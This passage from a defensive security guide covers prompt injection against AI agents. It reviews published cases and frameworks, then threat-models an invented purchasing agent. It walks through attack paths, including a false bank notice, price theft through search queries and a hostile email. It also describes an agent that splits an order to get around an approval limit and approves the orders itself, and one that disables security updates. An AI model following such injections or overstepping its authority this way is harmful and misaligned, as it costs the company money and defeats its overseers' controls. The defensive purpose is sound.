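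Still, his argument about rewording also applies to trained detectors, which Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks got past most of the time. Phrase lists also block harmless pages that a security team may need to read, such as research papers about injection.

A filter is still useful against attackers who reuse old wordings. It could remove, with little effort, copies of the template behind many of the injections in Khodayari and colleagues' survey. But a deployer shouldn't give an agent more access because it has a filter. By David C's reasoning, a task is unsuitable if the deployer can accept the possible loss only by assuming that the filter works.

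The agencies also recommend "deny lists" as limits on agents. Unlike a list of forbidden phrases, a list of forbidden actions can work however an attacker words the injection. For example, code can stop an agent from opening the payroll site, as long as it covers every route to the site.

Instructions to the model have a similar weakness to filters. The news site DIGIT quotes the NCSC's August advice not to "rely on prompting alone" and to combine prompts with technical and operational controls.

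### OWASP, the Frontier Model Forum and NIST

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications names threats but does not set an acceptable level of risk. The security company Cycode reports in its guide, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, that OWASP published the list on 9 December 2025 and based its ten categories on real incidents, including EchoLeak.

The first category is Agent Goal Hijack. LatticeFlow, which tests AI systems against such frameworks, describes it as an attacker manipulating an agent's objectives, choice of tasks or decisions. Methods include injection, deceptive tool outputs and forged messages between agents. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* also lists Human-Agent Trust Exploitation and Memory & Context Poisoning, which would cover a false supplier saved in an agent's memory.

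The security company Aikido highlights OWASP's principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This adds to least privilege by limiting what an agent may do on its own with the access it has. For example, two agents could share a supplier account, with one allowed to order freely and the other allowed only to fill the basket.

The joint guidance recommends OWASP's work for threat modelling. It also warns that an earlier OWASP list, for language models in general, may miss attacks specific to agents. OWASP's list for agents helps to fill that gap, but deployers still have to work out which of its ten threats could reach their own data.

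The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining fixed limits, such as sandboxes and restricted tools, with classifiers that may make mistakes, and it warns against relying on detection alone. For higher-risk uses, it describes a rule that no agent may have all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. For example, an email agent could have access to the inbox and the ability to send messages, but process mail only from trusted senders. The rule targets data theft, so an agent that follows it could still delete files or buy the wrong item.

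The Forum and the six government agencies disagree about sensitive tasks. The Forum considers some skilled and risk-tolerant users better placed to apply agents to "sensitive or high-stakes use cases", and asks deployers to weigh security against usability. The agencies would exclude sensitive tasks for now and put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. The Forum's members sell the models behind many agents, so they gain from wider use, while security agencies lose little when a company goes without agents. Skill does not guarantee safe use either, since people with technical expertise in Li and colleagues' experiment were slightly worse than others at noticing a compromised agent.

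NIST, the US standards institute, asked companies, researchers and security specialists in January for their views on developing and deploying agents securely (*CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, 2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative also covers the testing of agents and standards for how they work together, and may lead to guidance that affects procurement and, in regulated sectors, supervision. The request gives deployers no controls to apply, but common tests would make it easier to compare vendors' claims.

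### Whether to block AI browsers

In a December 2025 report quoted in Thurrott's *Gartner*, the analyst firm Gartner advised companies' security chiefs to block "all AI browsers in the foreseeable future". Gartner defines an AI browser as one with both an AI sidebar, which can summarise the open page, and an agent that can act on websites. Its main examples are Comet and Atlas.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*, Gartner wants companies to block AI browsers only until they can manage the risks adequately. *Gartner Urges CISOs to Block AI Browsers Over Security Risks*, Particle.news' summary of press coverage, reports an exception for companies that complete a rigorous risk assessment and impose strict controls, including limited privileges and active monitoring.

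Injection is only one of Gartner's reasons. An agent might also make an expensive mistake in a purchase, enter a password on a phishing site or complete an employee's security training for them. Gartner also worries that browsers send sensitive data to cloud services. Better resistance to injection would not prevent this, and blocking AI browsers would only partly prevent it, because staff can paste the same data into a chatbot.

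The best case for blocking is that these agents can reach a lot of data and systems, and the deployer can do little about their flaws. An agent in a logged-in browser has the employee's access, Wang and colleagues made Atlas leak private data in most of their runs, and people often approve harmful requests. It is also easier to lift a ban when products improve than to restrict an agent once staff depend on it. David C compares the situation to SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on databases but lacked protection. About a decade of break-ins and data leaks followed before safer defaults became common.

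Critics reply that a ban would not work. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) calls it "futile" because the technology has already spread throughout companies. Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma Browser* points out that companies can easily block Comet or Atlas but not Chrome, which many of them already use. Palo Alto Networks sells companies a competing browser, but the problem is real now that Chrome has its own agent. A company that relies on Chrome would need to turn off or restrict the agent and leave the rest of the browser available.

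An employee of the computer maker Dell argues in TechRadar's *Agentic AI is reaching the desktop. Is your security strategy ready?* that companies should offer staff an approved way to use agents. He cites a survey of 685 chief information officers, 84% of whom believed employees were creating AI agents and applications faster than IT departments could govern them. The survey records executives' beliefs about tools that employees build. It doesn't show that staff evade bans on AI browsers, or that an approved product stops them from using others. A company could gather better evidence by counting connections to unapproved agents on its own network before and after a ban, though this would miss personal devices.

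The stronger argument for bounded use is that many tasks don't need the access that makes an attack damaging. An agent that reads public pages in a separate browser, without accounts or internal files, cannot leak payroll records. A deployer may reasonably accept the remaining risks for a task such as comparing kettles. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers already offer a "logged out" mode for agents.

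Newer models have somewhat weakened the case for blocking. No injection succeeded in Anthropic's browser tests of Opus 5, which came months after Gartner's advice. But a more resistant model makes a successful attack less likely without limiting what the attacker could reach, and the tests don't cover other vendors' agents.

The available evidence supports blocking agents in employees' everyday logged-in browsers, at least where those employees can access sensitive data. It also supports letting isolated agents read public pages, which is compatible with both Gartner's reported exception and the six agencies' limit to low-risk tasks.

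Cases in between depend on whether the deployer can cap the loss without relying on the model. Suppose an agent has its own account with one supplier, and the supplier's system caps its orders at £100 a month and delivers only to the office. If the account holds no other data, a hijacked agent could waste up to £100 a month, which the company can weigh against the time its staff save. An agent that uses an employee's own account, with a saved card and an editable delivery address, has no such cap.

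## Building a threat model, step by step

A deployer can start a threat model from published cases. The table compares Brave's attack on Comet, the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, Google's design for Chrome's agent and the research system SPIDES.

| Case | Where hostile content enters | Authority the agent holds | How harm leaves | Which boundary fails or holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | A hidden Reddit comment on the page the user wants summarised | The user's logged-in sessions, including Gmail | A public reply to the comment | The separation between sites fails because the agent carries data across it |
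| EchoLeak | An outside email that Copilot retrieves | Read access to whatever the employee can open | An image that the browser loads automatically | The separation between outside mail and internal files fails, and so does the list of allowed domains |
| Chrome's design | Any page on the sites admitted for the task | Logged-in sessions on those sites | An admitted site, for example through a form | The limit on sites holds if a model admits the right ones, but text within a site has no such limit |
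| SPIDES | Untrusted sites, and reviews or advertisements on trusted ones | The user's accounts on trusted sites | An action the user wrongly approves, or data with a wrong label | The check before each action holds if the labels are correct |

In every case, text from outsiders reaches a system that can use somebody's accounts or files. The cases differ in how well the system is protected against that text causing a harmful action. Comet had very little protection, and Copilot's filters had gaps. Chrome and SPIDES both use ordinary code to refuse some actions, whatever the model proposes. Chrome's code checks which site an action affects, while SPIDES's code checks where the data behind the action came from. SPIDES can therefore stop a hostile review from triggering a purchase on the shop's own site, which Chrome's limit on sites would allow.

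The evidence behind the last column is uneven. The failures in Comet and Copilot occurred in released products, but Google has published no error rates for Chrome's models, and Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES only on their own websites.

### An agent for a purchasing department

In this invented example, a distributor buys kitchen appliances from 60 suppliers and sells them to hotels. Each morning, a buyer gives an agent a list of products to restock. The agent checks prices and stock on suppliers' websites, searches the web for cheaper offers, reads suppliers' emails in a shared mailbox and drafts orders in the internal purchasing system. Once the buyer approves a draft, the system sends the order to the supplier, and the accounts department pays the invoice to the bank account on the supplier's record.

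In the first version, the agent runs in the buyer's logged-in browser and uses the buyer's account in the purchasing system. Everything it reads during the job goes into one context window. This version is quick to set up because nobody has to create accounts or connect systems.

### Assets and accounts

The distributor lists what it could lose, along with the access that puts each item within the agent's reach.

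| Asset | What could go wrong | The agent's access in the first version |
|---|---|---|
| Money owed to suppliers | A payment goes to a stranger | The buyer's account can edit bank details on supplier records |
| Negotiated prices | A competitor or another supplier learns them | The order history shows them |
| Orders | The company buys the wrong product or quantity | The buyer's account can edit orders and approve them up to £10,000 |
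| The shared mailbox | A stranger reads quotes or writes as the company | The browser is signed in |
| The buyer's payroll and other accounts | A stranger reads or changes personal data | The browser is signed in there too |

A list of only the assets needed for the task would omit the last row, because ordering kettles doesn't require payroll. The last column also shows access that the distributor can remove immediately. The agent needs to draft orders, but it doesn't need to approve them or change anyone's bank details.

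### Components and trust boundaries

The next step is a diagram of the components and the data that passes between them. A rough one is enough:

```
supplier sites, search results, emails --> context window
purchasing system (prices, records)    --> context window
context window --> model on the provider's servers --> agent program
agent program  --> purchasing system --> buyer --> supplier and accounts
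agent program  --> web pages, search service, outside mailboxes
```

Every arrow crosses a trust boundary. For each arrow, the distributor asks what checks the data and whether that check depends on a model's judgement.

The arrow from the model to the agent program matters most. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib advise treating a model's output as potentially unsafe once the model has received a page's contents, even if the user's request was trustworthy. The agent program is the last place where code can block a proposed action, but the first version doesn't block any.

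The diagram should continue past the agent to whoever relies on its work. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a hypothetical procurement agent whose output other agents gradually come to trust. At the distributor, the accounts department trusts the supplier record in the same way. It pays into whatever account is listed there and has no reason to ask who entered the number.

### Sources and the people who can write to them

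| Source | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| A supplier's website | The supplier, its web agency, reviewers or other sellers if the site admits them, and anyone who breaks in |
| Search results and the pages they lead to | Any site owner or advertiser |
| Emails in the shared mailbox | Anyone who has the address |
| The purchasing system | Staff, and suppliers whose product descriptions staff have imported |
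| The agent's memory, if it has one | Anyone who wrote something the agent read earlier |

The purchasing system is internal, but trusting everything in it would be a mistake, because the agent could read a hostile sentence in an imported product description. Copilot's designers made a similar mistake when they treated every email in an employee's inbox as company knowledge.

This list of writers also gives the list of adversaries. Reddy and Gujral define EchoLeak's attacker by its goal, what it can do (send email to the organisation) and what it cannot do (query Copilot). The distributor can describe its adversaries in the same way. A rival can publish web pages but cannot log in to the purchasing system. A supplier's sales representative can send emails that staff will believe. Someone who has broken into a supplier's website can change anything on it.

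### Actions and outbound channels

| Action | What it can change | What it can carry out of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Open a page | Usually nothing | Data in the web address |
| Search the web | Nothing | The words of the query |
| Fill in a supplier's enquiry form | Sends a request in the company's name | Whatever the agent types |
| Reply to an email | May commit the company to something | Anything in the message or its attachments |
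| Edit or approve an order | Products, quantities, delivery address and spending | Notes on the order, which the supplier receives |
| Edit a supplier's record | Bank account and contact details | Nothing directly |

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) calls the ways a tool could leak data "almost limitless", since any web request, image or link can carry data out. The distributor should therefore expect its list to be incomplete. For instance, every search query sends words to another company, but people tend to think of searching as reading and may leave it out.

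The distributor can use these lists to trace paths from a source to an asset. Reddy and Gujral set out EchoLeak step by step and name the defence that each step got past. The distributor can lay out attacks that have not happened yet in the same way, to see which steps have no defence.

### A false bank account on a supplier's page

An attacker breaks into a small supplier's website and adds a notice to its payment page. According to the notice, the supplier has changed banks and customers should pay into a new account from the first of the month.

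1. The buyer asks the agent to draft this week's order and make sure the supplier's details are up to date.
2. The agent compares the website with the supplier's record and finds two different account numbers.
3. The agent saves the number from the website in the record, which the buyer's account permits.
4. The buyer approves the order. Its products, quantities and prices are all correct.
5. The goods arrive, and accounts pays the £12,000 invoice to the attacker.

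The notice contains no instruction to an AI system. Zverev and colleagues call this kind of attack *data injection*, in which the attacker supplies false data that the task relies on. A detector would have nothing unusual to flag, because suppliers do change banks. Even a model that never followed instructions on web pages could make the update, because the buyer had asked for current details.

SPIDES might not stop it either. A distributor might reasonably list its regular suppliers as trusted sites, where unlabelled text counts as trusted, so the attacker's notice would pass unquestioned.

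### Confidential prices in a search query

A rival wants to know what the distributor pays for a popular kettle. It publishes a page about the kettle that ranks well in search results, and hides an injection in the page. The injection directs agents to confirm the offer by searching for an invented product name, together with their company's name and the price it now pays for the kettle.

1. The agent looks up the current price, £14.20, in the order history so that it can recognise a cheaper offer.
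2. It searches the web for the kettle and opens the rival's page.
3. It follows the injection and searches for the invented name, the distributor's name and "14.20".
4. The rival's site is the only one that uses the invented name. The rival finds the query in the report that Google provides to site owners.

Trail of Bits got data out of agents through searches of this kind. Blocking the rival's site after the agent has read the page would not stop the leak, because the stolen price travels through the search engine. The query may also bypass the distributor's firewall if the model's provider runs the search, as with the ShadowLeak attack on ChatGPT.

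Prices can also leak without a hostile page. An agent looking for a cheaper supplier might reasonably search for the kettle "under £14.20", which reveals the price to the search company, though not to the rival.

### An order changed by a hostile email

The distributor has drafted an order for 40 kettles at £14.20 each, a total of £568. A sales representative at the supplier, who earns commission, emails the shared mailbox to say that the kettle has been discontinued, that its replacement costs the same and that the minimum order is now 400.

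The agent's job includes updating draft orders to match suppliers' emails, so it replaces the product and raises the quantity to 400, for a total of £5,680. The buyer sees a tidy draft order to a familiar supplier, within the £10,000 limit, and approves it. A stranger using an address that resembles the supplier's could get the order changed in the same way, for instance to disrupt the distributor's business.

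A rule never to act on instructions in emails would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from processing real changes from suppliers. The underlying fault is that nobody has decided what a supplier's email may change. A supplier knows which kettles it still makes and can set a minimum order, but only the distributor can decide whether it wants 400 of them.

### An agent that oversteps with no attacker present

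An agent can cause losses similar to an attacker's even when every source is honest, though threat models usually start from an adversary. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. This is "specification gaming", in which an agent meets the wording of a goal but defeats its purpose. The guidance also warns that agents may misread vague requests.

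Suppose the buyer asks the agent to make sure the company doesn't run out of kettles before Christmas. The agent estimates that this will take 900 kettles, which cost £12,780. A buyer acting alone may approve orders of up to £10,000, so the agent splits the purchase into two orders of £6,390 each. It approves both itself, because it is working in the buyer's account and can use the approval button.

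The purchasing system accepts the orders because each is within the limit and comes from a valid login. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. The buyer meant to delegate the drafting, but the account also allowed approval. The incidents behind the NCSC's August advice show that this risk is real.

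### Ranking the paths

The distributor can compare the paths by harm, reversibility and exposure. Exposure here means how many people could start a path and how often the agent would encounter their content.

| Path | Harm | Reversibility | Exposure in the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| False bank account | £12,000 for one invoice, more if nobody notices | Poor once the payment has gone | Anyone who can break into one of 60 supplier sites |
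| Leaked prices | A weaker position in later negotiations | None | Any site that ranks well in a search |
| Overstepping | £12,780 of stock, perhaps more than the company can sell | Good until the supplier dispatches it | Any loosely worded request |
| Hostile email | £5,680 of unwanted stock | Good until the supplier dispatches it | Anyone who has the mailbox address |

It is more useful to start with the losses that the company cannot reverse and order the rest by exposure than to score each column from one to five and multiply the scores, as some companies would. The false bank account then comes first, followed by the leaked prices. Multiplying scores would suggest more precision than the evidence allows, because nobody has measured how often attackers target purchasing agents.

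The hostile email and the overstepping agent are probably more likely than a break-in at a supplier, since neither requires technical skill from an attacker. But they rank lower because a buyer who notices the mistake can usually cancel the order. The ranking changes if suppliers refuse cancellations or goods leave the warehouse within an hour.

### The redesign

Limiting what each part of the system can reach protects the distributor more than adding an injection detector to the first version. The detector might catch the hidden text on the rival's page, but it would not stop the bank notice or the split order.

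The second version has three agents. A research agent reads websites, a mail reader processes suppliers' emails, and an ordering agent drafts orders. They pass each other only fixed fields, such as a product code, a price or a quantity, and ordinary code rejects anything else.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | The buyer's own, with every login | A separate one without logins, for the research agent only |
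| Context window | Websites, emails and negotiated prices together | One for each agent, with prices only in the ordering agent's |
| Purchasing account | The buyer's, with approval rights | The ordering agent's own, which can only create drafts |
| Supplier emails | Can lead directly to changes in an order | Lead only to a proposed change, which a buyer accepts or rejects |
| Outgoing email | The agent can send replies | No agent can send email |
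| Bank details | The agent can edit them | Only accounts can edit them, after a phone call |

**The false bank account.** The research agent can report that a supplier's website shows a different account number, but no agent can change the bank details on record. Someone in accounts checks the change by phoning the supplier on the number already on file, because the attacker may have supplied any phone number that came with the new details.

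To prevent price leaks, the research agent receives only a product code and a quantity. It can search freely because it never receives the current price of £14.20. It returns the offers it finds, and code in the purchasing system compares them with that price. The buyer enters requests in a form without a free-text field, because typing "find this for under £14.20" would put the price back in the agent's context window.

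**The hostile email.** The mail reader extracts the order number, the type of change, the new product code and the new quantity. The buyer sees the old and new versions side by side, with the sender's address and the original email. If a change would more than double the quantity, a second buyer must also accept it. Buyers will still miss some harmful changes, as the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study did. A dishonest representative could also describe a real product with a real minimum order, so every field would pass the code's checks and the buyers would still have to ask whether the company needs 400 kettles.

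The ordering agent could overstep its authority, so it has no approval rights. A spending cap applies to the combined total of its drafts for each supplier in a week, so it can't avoid the cap by splitting an order. When it reaches the cap, it must stop and ask, following the Australian Signals Directorate's advice that agents stop and escalate uncertain cases.

Some purchasing systems let every account that can draft orders also approve them. In that case, the distributor could filter the requests that the agent's software sends to the system. Zverev and colleagues describe CELLMATE, a research system in which a website's operator lists what the site's web requests do, such as "place an order". CELLMATE blocks requests that the policy for the current task does not allow. The distributor could use this approach to allow "create draft" and block "approve order". But CELLMATE does not track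 whether untrusted content influenced a request, so it would still allow a draft for 400 kettles.

The redesign also makes the agent less useful. If a supplier writes that half the delivery will come a week late because of a strike, the message does not fit the fields, and a buyer has to read it. Buyers also have to answer suppliers' emails themselves. Some suppliers show trade prices only to customers who log in, which the research agent cannot do. For each of these suppliers, the distributor could run a separate session with that supplier's login and block every other site. A hijacked agent could then reveal a negotiated price only to the supplier that agreed to it, unless the supplier's site publishes what visitors write.

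### The lethal trifecta as a quick check

A full threat model takes time to build, but two rules from 2025 help a deployer spot dangerous designs early. One is Willison's lethal trifecta, the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. He advises users who mix tools from different sources to avoid having all three, because no vendor can protect them if they do.

A single tool can supply all three parts of the combination. Willison gives the example of GitHub's tool server for agents, which let an agent read public issues that anyone could file, open private code repositories and publish changes where an attacker could see them. The browser in the distributor's first version also supplies all three, because it opens the order history, reads strangers' pages and can search or send email.

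The second version of the design largely passes. The research agent has no private data, and the mail reader has no outbound channel. The ordering agent has private data, but it receives outside content only as fixed fields, and its drafts leave the company only after a buyer approves them.

The trifecta does not cover harm other than theft. Suppose the distributor had built a simpler agent that reads supplier emails and edits orders but cannot send anything out. This agent lacks the third part of the trifecta, yet the representative's email could still make it change an order from 40 kettles to 400. Willison acknowledges this gap in his *Prompt injection* series (2025) and welcomes a rule from Meta that covers it.

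### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as an order. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session. If a task needs all three without a fresh context window, the agent must work under supervision, either through human approval or another reliable check.

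The simpler email agent that passed the trifecta test needs supervision under this rule, because C includes changes of state. The agent reads outside emails, can access the purchasing system and edits orders.

The first version of the distributor's agent also has all three properties. The buyer approves its drafts, but not the search that reveals a price or the edit that changes a bank account. Supervision only works if it covers every action through which a hijacked agent could do serious harm.

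In the second version, the research agent has A and C, much like the web research assistant in one of Meta's examples, which runs in a sandbox without the user's saved sessions. The mail reader has A and B. The ordering agent has B and C if the fixed fields count as trustworthy. They are only partly trustworthy because, although a product code cannot contain an instruction, an outsider may have chosen the wrong one. The distributor should therefore keep requiring the buyer's approval, even though a generous reading of the rule would make it unnecessary.

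The rule does not prevent an agent from exceeding its authority. Suppose the ordering agent works only from the company's own stock figures. It has B and C but not A, so the rule permits it to act alone. With the buyer's account, it could still split an order to get around the approval limit. Meta states that the rule does not cover agents' mistakes, excessive privileges, or less serious results of injection, such as false information in an answer.

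Willison also objected to the rule's treatment of agents with A and C, which Meta's original diagram marked as "safe", like every other pair of properties. He argued that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Ayzenberg's answer is consistent, but it leaves the deployer to decide which systems matter. A deployer might consider a supplier's enquiry form harmless, but a hijacked research agent could use such forms to send 60 suppliers false requests in the distributor's name.

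Memory creates another gap, because the rule counts properties only within a session. If the distributor's agents shared a memory, the research agent could save a false note about a supplier, and the ordering agent could act on it the following month. Each session would satisfy the rule, but together they would have all three properties. The distributor can switch shared memory off or treat everything in it as untrusted. Test scores are little help with this risk, because *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) found no benchmark that covers attacks that develop across sessions.

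If a design fails either check, that is a good reason to change it before doing anything else. A design that passes both is still vulnerable to the false bank account if the payment process accepts an account number from an agent without verifying it.

### The remaining risk, its owners and reviews

The distributor then records the risks that remain after the new controls are in place. In its guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate asks organisations to define in their policies who owns an agent's risks. The owner should be accountable for the loss and have the authority to switch the agent off. A developer who maintains the software usually has neither that accountability nor that authority.

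| Remaining risk | Owner | What triggers a review |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts accepts false bank details, most likely for a new supplier with no phone number on file | Head of finance | A change of bank details without a record of the call |
| A website gives the research agent a false price or stock level | Head of purchasing | An invoice that differs from the offer the agent reported |
| A buyer accepts a harmful change from an email | Head of purchasing | A buyer accepts a planted test email, or almost nobody rejects a change for a month |
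| Searches reveal which products the company wants | Head of purchasing | A new search provider, or a product that the company wants to keep secret |
| The ordering agent buys too much within its cap | Head of purchasing | Drafts reach the weekly cap twice in a month |

The figures in the last column are starting points that the distributor can adjust with experience. Staff must be able to observe each trigger, so the threat model also determines which events the agents' logs must record. The list of sources is also the basis for rules about which ones the agents may use.

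Changes such as a new model, a new tool, an additional mailbox or a vendor update that switches on memory should lead to a review even if nothing has gone wrong. The distributor doesn't have to repeat the whole exercise each time. If the research agent becomes able to read PDF catalogues, for example, the team adds the people who can write such files to the list of sources and traces the paths that start with them.

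The distributor could also introduce the agents one at a time. The six agencies would limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive work. The research agent comes closest to that, because it has no accounts and handles no prices. The ordering agent handles confidential prices, so a strict reading of the agencies' advice would exclude it even after the redesign. If the distributor deploys it anyway, the head of purchasing should sign off on that decision separately.

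## Writing a policy for untrusted sources

The distributor's threat model lists who can write to each source. Based on that list, a source policy sets what an agent may do after it reads a source. A good starting point is a rule David C quotes from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a language model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to that party's. In his example, a model reads emails from strangers. The company would not give a stranger access to privileged tools, so the model shouldn't have that access while it reads a stranger's email.

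### The privilege-drop rule

To apply the rule, a deployer can ask what the author could do by contacting the company directly. A supplier's sales representative can propose a change to an order but cannot approve it, so an agent that has read the representative's email may do no more than record a proposed change. The rule also limits what information the agent may have. An agent on a supplier's website may have access to the price that supplier agreed with the distributor, because the supplier already knows it, but should not have access to other suppliers' prices.

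The privilege-drop rule is stricter than limiting an agent to its user's own access. Berschadski writes that if employees are not authorised to access or export certain data, their agents won't be either, but an agent under that limit keeps all of the employee's access, whatever it reads. In one of his examples, an agent logs in to several billing platforms and reconciles their invoices. Under the privilege-drop rule, an agent that had read one supplier's invoice could not then log in to another supplier's platform, so the distributor would need a separate session for each.

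Taken literally, the rule would stop the purchasing agent from working. No outsider may place orders for the distributor, yet every order depends on prices and stock levels that outsiders report. The policy therefore needs a way to restore privileges, through either a person's approval or a check that outsiders cannot influence.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar principle: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper adds that the agent's output must not leak data, for example through a link, or manipulate what the agent does later. A source policy therefore has to cover outbound channels and memory as well as actions.

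### Several authors on one page

An agent that reads a supplier's whole product page, including reviews and advertisements, keeps only the privileges shared by everyone who wrote the content. Strangers wrote some of it, so the agent keeps only a stranger's privileges. If code removes the reviews and advertisements before the agent reads the page, the agent keeps the supplier's privileges.

A policy based only on domains cannot make this distinction, so trust has to depend on the author. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026), a study of tools that websites offer to agents, found that checking a tool's origin never blocked an attacker who shared an origin with the legitimate tools.

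It isn't always obvious who counts as the author. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) treats part of a page as user-generated if anyone other than the site's operator can change what it displays. On a forum, a post's timestamp counts as user-generated because the user chose when to post, but the word "created" beside it does not. Nikolić and colleagues instead ask whether the site's owner can vouch for the content. By their test, product listings that a supplier's website imports from other companies are untrusted, even though no customer wrote them.

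The distributor can use both tests for text and be more lenient with numbers. Seip and colleagues optionally show the agent prices, dates and ratings from untrusted parts of a page, because these values are too short to express an instruction. They can still be false.

### The policy table

The policy below is for the distributor's redesigned system, which has a research agent that has no logins, a mail reader, and an ordering agent that can only create drafts. A buyer approves every order before it leaves the company, so the approval column lists only additional decisions.

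| Source | May an agent read it? | May it go into memory? | Actions allowed afterwards | Actions that need approval | Outbound channels left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal records | Yes, the ordering agent | Yes, as fixed fields | Create drafts within the weekly cap | Drafts above the cap | The purchasing system |
| Contracted suppliers' pages | Yes, the research agent | Prices and stock levels, for seven days | Open pages, search, report fixed fields | Sending an enquiry form | Page requests and searches |
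| User-written content on approved sites | Only if the buyer asks for it | No | Open pages, search, report fixed fields | None; code blocks everything else | Page requests and searches |
| Open search results | Yes, the research agent | No | Open pages, search, report fixed fields | None; code blocks everything else | Page requests and searches |
| Inbound email and attachments | Yes, the mail reader | No | Propose a change in fixed fields | Every proposed change | None |

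The policy allows the same actions for user-written content and open search results because anyone could have written either. The agent skips reviews by default because reading them would stop it from saving a supplier's prices or asking to send an enquiry form.

Text stays in its author's row even when someone moves it. Product descriptions that staff import into the purchasing system still belong to the suppliers' row, so the ordering agent does not see them. An email attachment saved to a shared drive is still treated as an email attachment. A link or image in an agent's report could leak data, so the buyer's screen shows reports as plain text.

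### Unknown and mixed sources

Any source not listed in the policy falls under open search results. The research agent may read it but cannot store anything from it or submit a form.

Seip and colleagues' results support cautious defaults. They compared two systems that hide untrusted parts of a page from an agent. Their own hides everything except what its rules mark as trusted, while Nikolić and colleagues' system shows everything except what its rules mark as untrusted. On web pages, Seip and colleagues' system revealed none of the free text that outsiders could change, while the other revealed 37% to 44%. Part of the gap may come from Seip and colleagues' broader definition of untrusted content, since Nikolić and colleagues found in their own tests that their system missed far less.

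The cautious default also hid 56% to 77% of the trusted elements, compared with about 5% for the alternative. A research agent that saw so little of each new site would find few cheaper offers. The distributor therefore lets the agent read unknown pages and restricts what it can do afterwards. Nikolić and colleagues suggest relying on weaker defences, such as detectors, for sites outside a trusted list. That is acceptable only if an attack from those sites could do little harm.

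When a session uses several sources, it may do only what every source's row in the policy allows. Provenance labels already work this way, so a summary of a supplier's page and a stranger's blog post is labelled as coming from both. In *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026), each label records the channel, person and device that an item came from.

For the research agent, code can apply the rule to whole sessions. Suppose the agent reads a contracted supplier's price for a kettle, saves it and then opens a search result. For the rest of the session, it cannot save anything or ask to send an enquiry form, even if it returns to the supplier's website. The price it saved earlier keeps its original label.

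### Memory and clean sessions

*Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a system that assigns each memory a trust level when it is written, based on the channel it came through. Whoever writes the memory can lower this level but cannot raise it above their own. The level does not show whether the memory is true, since a web page can be accurate and an internal record can be wrong.

The paper studies false memories that contain no recognisable attack. A false note about a newly approved kettle supplier could pass a content filter. The policy therefore limits agents to storing fixed fields and requires suppliers' prices to be deleted after a week. The agents cannot remember that a supplier closes early on Fridays, for instance, unless a buyer adds it to the internal records.

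A session is clean again only when it starts with a new context window and no free text from the old one. Telling the agent to forget a page is not enough. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* lists many other places where a page's influence can persist, including configuration files, the clipboard, contact entries and the summaries that programs write to shorten a long conversation. Between sessions, the distributor's program deletes downloads and the browser profile, and passes on only fixed fields with their labels.

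Meta also allows a one-way switch within a session. An agent can start on the open web and then move to internal systems, provided it loses the ability to communicate externally. A single purchasing agent could collect offers online, then disconnect from the web and compare them with negotiated prices. It could not leak the prices, but a hostile page from the first stage could still distort its recommendation. A buyer would have to check the recommendation, and the agent could not reconnect until it started a clean session.

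### Redirects and embedded frames

Code classifies a page by its final address and checks every address in the redirect chain as an outbound request. If a contracted supplier's link redirects to an unlisted site, the session falls under the rules for open search results. Parker describes how Chrome uses a model to vet a new site when a page redirects to it. A distributor with 60 known suppliers can instead use a fixed list that includes the separate domains some of them use for catalogues.

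Each embedded frame follows the policy row for its own origin, and code removes frames from unlisted origins before the agent reads the page. Both rules address the attacks between frames and pages that Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe.

A frame should also never rank higher than the page around it. Villa and colleagues apply this principle in Prismata, where an inner section can have less trust than the section around it but never more. Without this rule, a stranger could display a supplier's real page in a frame and add a false notice above it, and the agent might treat both as the supplier's.

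These checks don't cover another company's script running in the supplier's own page, which could rewrite the price without changing the address.

### Confirming a fact before money moves

Seip and colleagues' system can restore trust in a value through what they call *endorsement*. The value itself must not influence the check.

1. A component that has not seen the value works out what to expect, using only trusted sources such as the user's instruction or a contact book.
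2. Ordinary code compares the value with that expectation.
3. If they match, the agent may use the value. An attacker can make the check fail but cannot get a value of their choice accepted.

The same principle improves the distributor's phone call about new bank details. The caller asks the supplier to read out its account number, and code compares it with the number in the notice. Reading out the number from the notice and asking whether it is right would be a weaker check, because a busy person may just agree. A second page on the supplier's website would not be an independent check, because someone who had broken into the site could change both pages.

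Email addresses need a similar check against the contact book. When Seip and colleagues tried ten of their attacks on commercial models, Claude Opus 5 resisted all of them, but Claude Sonnet 5 twice sent a sales report to an address that resembled a colleague's. Code that compared the addresses exactly would have caught the difference.

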